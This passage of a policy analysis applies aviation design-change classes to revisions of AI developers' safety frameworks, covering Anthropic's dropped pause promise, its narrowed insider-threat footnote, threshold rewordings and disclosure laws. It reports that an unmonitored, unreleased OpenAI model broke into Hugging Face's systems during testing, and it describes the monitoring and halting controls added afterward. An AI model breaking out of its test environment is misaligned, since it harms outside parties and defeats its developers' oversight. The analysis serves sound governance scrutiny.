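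An age limit would be simple, but a certificate's age is a poor guide to the age of the standards an airplane meets. The 737's certificate dates from 1967, yet most of the performance rules applied to the MAX are recent. A younger certificate could cover an airplane that had never been updated. A strict limit could also block small safety improvements to an old design, because the manufacturer would need a new certificate to make them.

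MITRE also advised against replacing exceptions with formal exemptions or findings of equivalent safety, according to the FAA. That reform would have made each departure from the latest rules more visible and harder to justify, but it would also have created a lot of work. The 737-900ER alone might have needed about 20 such decisions, many about parts Boeing had not significantly modified.

MITRE proposed making the standards most critical to safety less negotiable instead, which it thought could achieve much the same result as an age limit at lower cost. For example, an applicant might have almost no room to avoid a rule on fuel tank explosions but more room to avoid one on cabin fittings.

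This would direct the FAA's attention to the hazards that matter most, but someone would have to rank the rules, and manufacturers would have a reason to argue that expensive ones should rank lower. A rule's importance can also depend on the airplane. The alerting rule matters more on an airplane with complex automation than on a simple one, so a fixed ranking would need some way to account for the design.

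MITRE weighed two particular reforms against their costs, and its alternative would make some exceptions harder to get, so its advice doesn't endorse every existing exception.

### End dates for chosen exceptions

In 2022, the international regulators similarly proposed setting dates after which authorities would no longer grant exceptions to chosen standards. According to the FAA, the regulators wanted authorities to consider applying each new or amended standard to future design changes, newly built airplanes, and airplanes already in service.

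The crew alerting law works in much the same way, although Congress, not the FAA, set the dates:

| What the date covers | Date | What the law requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications to certify new or changed designs | From December 27, 2020 | A modern crew alerting system |
| Newly built MAX airplanes | From October 2027 | The two safety enhancements |
| MAX airplanes in service | From October 2029 | The same two enhancements |

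Congress first tied the law's requirement to the date the FAA issued the certificate. Because of Boeing's delays, a rule meant for future airplanes threatened to apply to two models that were nearly finished, so Congress tied it to the application date instead. An application date is more predictable, because a manufacturer knows the standard before it does most of the design work. But it also lets a very late project keep an old standard. The FAA certified the MAX 10 almost six years after the cutoff, and the airplane still did not need the full alerting system.

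The FAA has also used a date to apply a new requirement to an old family of airplanes. In August 2016 it published a special condition on non-rechargeable lithium batteries for the 737-8. Its data sheet extends that condition to all 737 models, for changes that companies applied for after April 22, 2017. The regulators noted that authorities could also set such dates through part 26, the special retroactive rules, and the airlines' operating rules.

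If the FAA set an end date for grandfathering when it adopted a standard, it could estimate the cost of applying the standard to existing designs and ask for comments on that estimate. Manufacturers could then include the upgrade in their next derivative. Under the current system, they can ask for the same exception each time they change the airplane.

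## How AI developers revise their safety policies today

AI developers write their own safety policies, and no regulator has to approve a revision before it takes effect, whereas an airliner manufacturer needs the FAA's agreement before it can keep an older standard. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published a safety framework and revised it more than once. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026.

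### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is built around capability thresholds, which describe the abilities at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 8, has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access to sabotage the organizations that rely on them, and a fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research.

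OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Developers test how close a model is to a threshold, but the tests only approximate the danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, says that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often.

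The safeguards include programs called classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. They also include security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

Company executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the CEO and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

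### How the companies approve and announce changes

Anthropic has the more detailed procedure. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but the policy gives it no veto over revisions. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before its effective date and record the differences in a change log. It has also posted marked-up copies of several revisions, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy.

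Several OpenAI executives may propose updates to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department manages the process. OpenAI presents "material" updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The procedure is headed "Update and approval process", but OpenAI doesn't specify who approves an update or what makes one material.

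Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and outlined the main changes in a blog post. The company committed to updating the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy. That phrase also appears in the European Union's code of practice.

### What the law requires

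California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to publish "material modifications" to their safety protocols. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

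The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must record every update to their safety policies in a change log, including updates they consider immaterial.

| | California | New York | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duty | A material modification | A material modification | Any update |
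| What the developer must do | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Publish the new text | Log how and why the text changed, with a version number and date, and give the EU's AI Office access within five business days of confirming it |
| Is "material" defined? | No | No | No, but the code gives examples of what could materially undermine a framework |
| Must a regulator approve first? | No | No | No |

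These duties may not apply to the best-known policies. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under California law and the EU code. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. Either company could apparently rewrite its better-known policy without triggering the 30-day duty, as long as it didn't change its compliance documents.

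The law can still affect which risks a company covers. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, saying that its risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, noting that the old Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI's legal framework now includes "harmful manipulation", presumably because the EU code requires developers to assess it. But OpenAI has set no capability tiers for that risk and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

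### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to its change log. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate protections before a model reached the next level.

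In Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to keeping its existing protections against its models helping with known weapons. But it says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding recommendations "unilaterally". It now promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

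| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |

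Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

The main objection to the new promises is that neither situation covers a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a promise to pause matters most. In such a race, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the new one does not. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its argument has some force, since pausing alone could make things worse. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody will pause. *Common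 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share. In aviation terms, Anthropic changed an assumption that the rest of its policy depended on.

The new conditions soon became relevant. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automating AI research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic thinks it has a "highly capable" model yet.

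On November 30, CEO Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing development itself "both infeasible and undesirable". The announcement weakens the claim that Anthropic would never hold back alone. It doesn't replace the old promise, though, because outsiders can't know whether the company would do the same next time.

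### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Separately, during testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI cited both events as signs of growing risk.

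OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

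According to OpenAI's account of the breach, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do. Under the old approach, monitoring started only when a model reached a threshold, so it could fail if the developer misjudged the model. OpenAI therefore made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. The new system checks every token (a small unit of text) that a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

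OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wrote that the rigor of the aviation and nuclear power industries would be hard to match, and that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the rules for research: models train without internet access, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

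| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Rules announced from August to November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When safeguards during development apply | When a model reaches the Critical level | Monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at Sol's level or above; no internet access during training |
| What the safeguards must achieve | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | Includes specific targets, such as an alarm within 30 minutes and a halt within 35 seconds |

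The new rules are easier to check than the old ones. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an unnamed reviewer complained that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The reviewer also worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks, where OpenAI ran into trouble the following year.

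But the new rules are spread across several posts, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. Outsiders can't yet tell which parts of the 2025 text still apply, or whether the thresholds have moved. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The revision looks large, but nobody outside the company can classify it with confidence until the full text appears.

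### A footnote about insiders

A much smaller edit can also weaken a safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to apply a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, which included defenses against theft of a model's weights. The policy listed attackers whom those defenses did not have to stop, and on May 14 Anthropic lengthened that list by changing a footnote.

| | Insiders whom the ASL-3 defenses did not have to stop |
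| --- | --- |
| Before May 14, 2025 | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| From May 14, 2025 | All sophisticated insiders, and all state-compromised insiders |

After the change, the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic argued in its change log that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's restrictions, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

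Anthropic (2026) describes the edit on its policy page as "a minor revision". The company activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 eight days after making the edit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have failed its own standard, but Anthropic's reasoning has a gap. A single employee who stole the weights could post them online, which would give large numbers of people the unguarded model that Anthropic was worried about. Theft may be less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic didn't estimate the likelihood of either. The edit was short and left the rest of the policy intact, but it reduced what a safeguard had to do, so its length doesn't reliably indicate its class.

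### A clarification, and an edit that was more than one

In version 3.1, effective April 2, 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause development or deployment even when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic explained that this had always been true and that readers had found the earlier text unclear. The addition neither created nor removed a duty, so it only clarified the wording. The provision is weak because the current text commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider" a pause.

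In the same version, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automating AI research, and that edit is harder to classify. The old wording referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean that AI's capabilities would improve twice as fast, and others that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of computing power.

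On its policy page, Anthropic presented both changes in this edit as clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance. In the change log, it called them "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

Anthropic changed the threshold again in version 3.4. It decided that even a large speedup in research from AI tools would not cross the threshold if something else, such as a chip shortage, offset it and kept overall progress steady. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

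Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and METR later considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, according to Zinner. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, so close to the threshold of 2 that the choice of what to measure could decide whether Anthropic had crossed it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not done so by July 15.

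## Sorting AI safety policy revisions with the aviation classes

Aviation's classes could apply to AI in two ways. If a company's safety policy is treated as the design, each new version is a design change, and the classes sort versions by how much they alter the company's commitments. If the AI model is treated as the design, the policy takes the place of the airworthiness standards. The classes would then help determine whether a new model can rely on an older model's tests and which version of the policy it has to meet.

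Anthropic's edit to its footnote on insiders raises both questions, because eight days later the company applied the loosened security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. An aircraft manufacturer can't rewrite a standard shortly before certifying an airplane to it.

Developers and the EU already have rules on reusing a model's test results, but the classes below for policy revisions are only a proposal, adapted from the FAA's definitions.

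### When a new model can rely on old tests

AI developers often derive new models from existing ones. They may distill a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, fine-tune a model by training it further, or quantize a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Testing every such model from scratch would repeat a lot of work.

Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI ordinarily takes no extra safety measures for a model derived in one of these ways if the original didn't reach the High threshold, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable.

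An unaltered model can need new tests if the company changes how people can use it. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model and publishing its weights. A classifier on OpenAI's servers can't screen conversations with a model that people run on their own computers, so earlier findings about that safeguard don't apply to that model. The FAA reasons similarly about an old fuel tank when a new tank changes how fuel moves through the system.

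Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already complies. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation for such a model, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison relies on benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture. Usually only the company that developed both models has that information, so the exemption mainly helps developers extend their own product lines, much as an old type certificate helps its holder.

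A developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for a model in this category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company need not update the report on such a model at its six-monthly review. It can also skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exemption is meant to save work, since a planned release has no bearing on whether the current model is safe.

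These rules resemble the similarity argument that decides whether an aircraft needs a new type certificate, but the argument is weaker for AI. An engineer can calculate how a heavier fuselage loads a wing, but nobody has a comparable formula for what further training will add to a model, and two models with equal benchmark scores may differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI cites a related problem, the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", as a reason why AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as aviation's. Old test results are therefore a better guide to a quantized copy of the tested model than to a version with months of extra reinforcement learning.

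#### The comparison point

Small changes between AI models can add up, as they do between aircraft. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Suppose a company releases three upgrades within six months, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the previous model. No single upgrade reaches the fourfold threshold, but the last model has about 5.8 times the effective compute of the one the company originally assessed (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8).

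Anthropic has since replaced the number with a judgment of whether a model is "significantly more capable". It still compares the model with those it has analyzed, so a release without an analysis doesn't move the comparison point, but an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, is enough to move it. Anthropic can therefore restart the count by publishing an analysis, whatever it concludes, while an aircraft manufacturer has to meet newer standards.

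Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework has an equivalent of aviation's application date, which fixes the version of the standards that a design must meet. That date mainly protects aviation applicants from new requirements, but in AI it could also protect the public from policies being loosened late in a model's development. If each model had to meet at least the policy in force when its training began, the older footnote on insiders would still have applied to Claude Opus 4.

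### The classes translated for a policy

Section 21.93 lists the characteristics that a minor change must leave alone, such as weight, balance and strength. A safety policy needs its own list of protections:

- the risks it covers
- the thresholds at which safeguards apply
- the evidence the company must have
- what the safeguards must withstand
- what the company must do if the safeguards fall short
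- who reviews its decisions, and what it publishes

The classes then translate as follows.

| Class | Test for an aircraft | Test for a safety policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | No appreciable effect on the listed characteristics | No appreciable effect on any listed protection |
| Major | Any other change | Any other revision |
| Significant | The general configuration, principles of construction or certification assumptions change | The policy's structure, the kind of evidence it requires or its assumptions change |
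| Substantial | Most of the existing evidence no longer applies | Most of the evidence and reasoning behind the old policy no longer supports the new one |

The FAA never defined "appreciable", but a workable test for the effect of a policy revision is whether the old and new texts would require the company to act differently in some realistic situation. A reader who thinks a revision is major has to describe such a situation, and the company can then give a specific answer.

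Counting edited words is a poor way to sort policy revisions. The tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) grades edits to company policies by severity and counts the sentences changed. On July 6, 2026, it recorded that OpenAI had removed a title line from the *Frontier Governance Framework* and added the word "Loading...". It graded the edit low severity and counted two modified sentences. The grade was sensible, but Anthropic's footnote on insiders would also have produced a very low count.

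The criterion about evidence corresponds to an aircraft's principles of construction. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This revision would have been significant even if the thresholds had stayed the same, because outsiders could no longer check a result against a test the company had chosen beforehand.

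Each class of revision also needs its own requirements. Anthropic currently uses the same approval procedure to correct a typo as to rewrite the policy. A company that adopted the classes could just log a minor revision. For a major revision, it could publish a marked-up copy and explain its reasons. For a significant revision, it could also get an outside review before the new text took effect. After a substantial revision, it would have to justify the whole policy again, including commitments whose wording hadn't changed.

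### The four revisions classified

| Revision | Best class | Another fair reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Substantial | Significant, because many safeguards survived |
| OpenAI's rewrite, August to November 2026 | Significant, until the full text appears | Major, if the thresholds and structure stay the same |
| Anthropic's footnote on insiders, May 2025 | Major | Significant, because it relies on a new assumption about how harm would happen |
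| Anthropic's version 3.1, April 2026 | Minor for the pause wording, major for the threshold | Minor throughout, because Anthropic was explaining what it had always meant |

#### Version 3.0

In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. That changed a basic assumption, so the revision was at least significant. A reader could reasonably class it no higher than that, because Anthropic kept its protections against known weapons and the evidence that those protections work still applies.

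But evidence that a safeguard works doesn't show when a company may proceed without one. The old policy relied on the argument that Anthropic would always have adequate safeguards before going further, while the new one argues that the world could be less safe if Anthropic alone stopped. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and then evaluated version 3.0 as a new document, which is roughly how the FAA treats a substantial change. Classifying the revision as substantial is the better reading because the surviving safeguards don't support the new argument.

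#### OpenAI's rewrite

The FAA would group together OpenAI's new monitoring, its ban on internet access during training and its emergency halts, because they all help contain models that are still in development. Together they are a significant change because an assumption in the old framework failed. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking.

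Another reader could argue that OpenAI has kept its framework's thresholds and only added safeguards. Without the rewritten text, nobody outside the company can rule that out. The FAA can reclassify a change if the design evolves during certification, and a reviewer of AI policies could likewise assign a revision a provisional class.

#### The footnote

Anthropic called this edit minor, but it was major because the old and new texts differ on whether the company's defenses must stop a skilled employee acting alone.

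By analogy with the FAA's product-level test, the edit was probably too narrow to also be significant, though this is a closer question. Anthropic's justification assumed that a jailbreak was a more likely danger than theft, so an assumption changed if the security standard had previously rested on a different view of the danger. But the edit affected one kind of attacker in one standard, and Anthropic kept the rest of the policy.

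Aviation is a poor guide for AI safety policies in one respect. A manufacturer can make an airplane safer by approving it for a narrower range of speeds and altitudes, because pilots will stay within those limits. Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its defenses had to stop, but the attackers it excluded can still attack.

#### Version 3.1

The FAA classifies unrelated changes separately, and the same can be done when one version of a safety policy contains several. Anthropic's statement that it remained free to pause was a minor change because it created no duty. The new wording of the threshold for automating AI research was a major change because it could affect whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If AI tools made researchers twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress, Anthropic would be over the threshold under one reading of the old text but not under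 the new text.

Even if Anthropic never intended that reading, outsiders can rely only on the text. The FAA likewise approves drawings and specifications, not what the engineers had in mind. A company that corrects an ambiguity in its own favor should have to log the correction as a change.

### Small edits to one threshold

A reviewer can apply each version of a policy to the same hypothetical case and see whether the answer changes, though the edits can't be added up like small increases in an aircraft's weight.

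Suppose AI tools double the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, but a chip shortage holds back their experiments, so AI improves no faster than before. Would Anthropic have crossed its threshold for automated research?

| Version | What had to happen | Has Anthropic crossed the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI fits two years of progress into one | Yes, on one reading |
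| 3.1, April 2026 | AI's overall capabilities improve twice as fast | Unclear, because the comparison could be with progress without AI tools |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The actual pace doubles | No |

Each edit looks like a clarification of the one before, but together they moved the case from arguably over the threshold to clearly under it. The combined change is major, and it affects Anthropic's commitments as well as the definition. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply, and the company must get an outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted.

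Zinner reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so the edits didn't keep the company below it for long. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, which makes the threshold easier to cross. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic reworded the policy to escape a commitment, but it doesn't change the class of the edits.

The result also depends on where the count begins. If version 3.0 was a substantial change, the count would normally restart there. But version 2.1, from March 2025, had a separate threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The current policy has no entry-level threshold.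 Apart from the test based on the pace of progress, its test is whether models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost.

A model that could replace only junior researchers would therefore have crossed a threshold in 2025, but today it would cross one only if progress also doubled. A count that started with version 3.0 would leave out this change. Crossing the old threshold obliged Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risks of misaligned models, and it now publishes risk reports every three to six months whether or not a model crosses a threshold. The example still supports the international aviation regulators' case for a fixed reference design. A reviewer could keep a set of hypothetical cases from the first version of a policy and apply every later version to all of them.

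Anthropic already does part of this work in its August 2026 risk report, which groups the policy changes since the previous report by subject, so a reader can see the revised research threshold in one place. Comparing the policy with its first version would also show how much it has changed since 2023.

### Size and direction

The strongest objection to borrowing these classes is that they measure the size of a change, while readers of an AI policy mostly want to know whether the company has loosened it. The FAA calls a redesigned wing major even if the wing gets stronger. By the same logic, a stricter monitoring rule and a weaker promise to pause could both be classed as significant.

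The acoustical change is a better model. Under the eCFR, a design change that may increase noise gets this label in addition to its minor or major class. A safety policy could have a similar extra label, "weakening", for any voluntary revision that may reduce a listed protection. The company could not avoid the label by arguing that the effect was small.

Version 3.0, the footnote, and the new threshold in version 3.1 would all get the label. The threshold would get it because it excluded a case that one reading of the old text had covered. The rules OpenAI has announced so far would not get the label, although the unpublished framework might.

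OpenAI's previous rewrite shows why the label would help. According to Fortune (2025), the company had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but in April 2025 it said it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing an updated framework.

To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival lacked comparable safeguards, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and acknowledge publicly that it was lowering its own safeguards. It would also have to keep them more protective than the rival's. Even a reader who finds these conditions reasonable could want to know that the new text allows weaker safeguards than the old one.

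Some revisions weaken one protection and strengthen another. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause but added regular risk reports. The reports shouldn't offset the lost promise, because a report doesn't stop a dangerous release. The label should name each protection that may have become weaker, and the company can describe the improvements alongside it.

A label with such a low bar would apply to some harmless edits. The noise rules handle this with specific exclusions, such as the one for temporary engine changes. Anthropic similarly promises in its policy to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes to its safeguards from significantly increasing risk, but treats temporary changes more leniently. It also says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". So the company already accepts that the direction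 of a change matters.

### Who sets the standard and who decides

By default, a significant change to an aircraft must meet standards that the FAA writes and updates. AI developers write both their safety policies and the standards for them, so a significant revision has no outside standard to meet. Classifying a revision as significant therefore can't have the same effect as it does in aviation.

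Competitors' practices could partly fill the gap. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. That gives the company an outside benchmark that can rise. But Anthropic decides whether the safeguard is better and doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Competition can also lead a company to weaken its safeguards, as OpenAI's clause about rivals shows. Section 21.101 makes no exception for a manufacturer whose competitors build less safe airplanes.

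Disclosure laws offer a different answer, because they don't depend on a technical standard. California's law doesn't define a "material modification", and the translated classes could supply a definition that counts every major or weakening revision as material. The company would still classify its own revisions, as aircraft manufacturers propose classes for their design changes, but outsiders would have a text and a test they could use to challenge the classification. The main limit is that the law may not cover the companies' best-known policies.

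Outside auditors could compare the old and new texts, apply both to the hypothetical cases, and report whether the company had chosen the right class. They wouldn't need to decide whether the revision was wise.

Anthropic already plans to have a third party review its compliance with its main procedures about once a year, without judging the outcomes. That review could also check the class of each revision. The FAA can reject a manufacturer's classification and withhold approval, but an auditor hired by the company can only report that it disagrees. The auditor would have to review each revision before it took effect, because a later report would come too late to stop a company from loosening a rule just before a release.

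Classifying revisions to the policy's text can also miss changes to commitments in other documents. Anthropic keeps many of its concrete goals in a separate roadmap, which it can alter without issuing a new version of the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company removed a goal on October 19, 2026, because it had finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks ahead of schedule. That was a good reason, but Anthropic could use the same process to drop a goal it had failed to meet. Just as an aircraft's type design includes all the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft, a review of an AI policy should include any document that contains the company's commitments.

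Companies can also change what they do without editing their safety policies. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused releases. Anthropic could end that pause without revising its policy, and there would then be no revision to classify.
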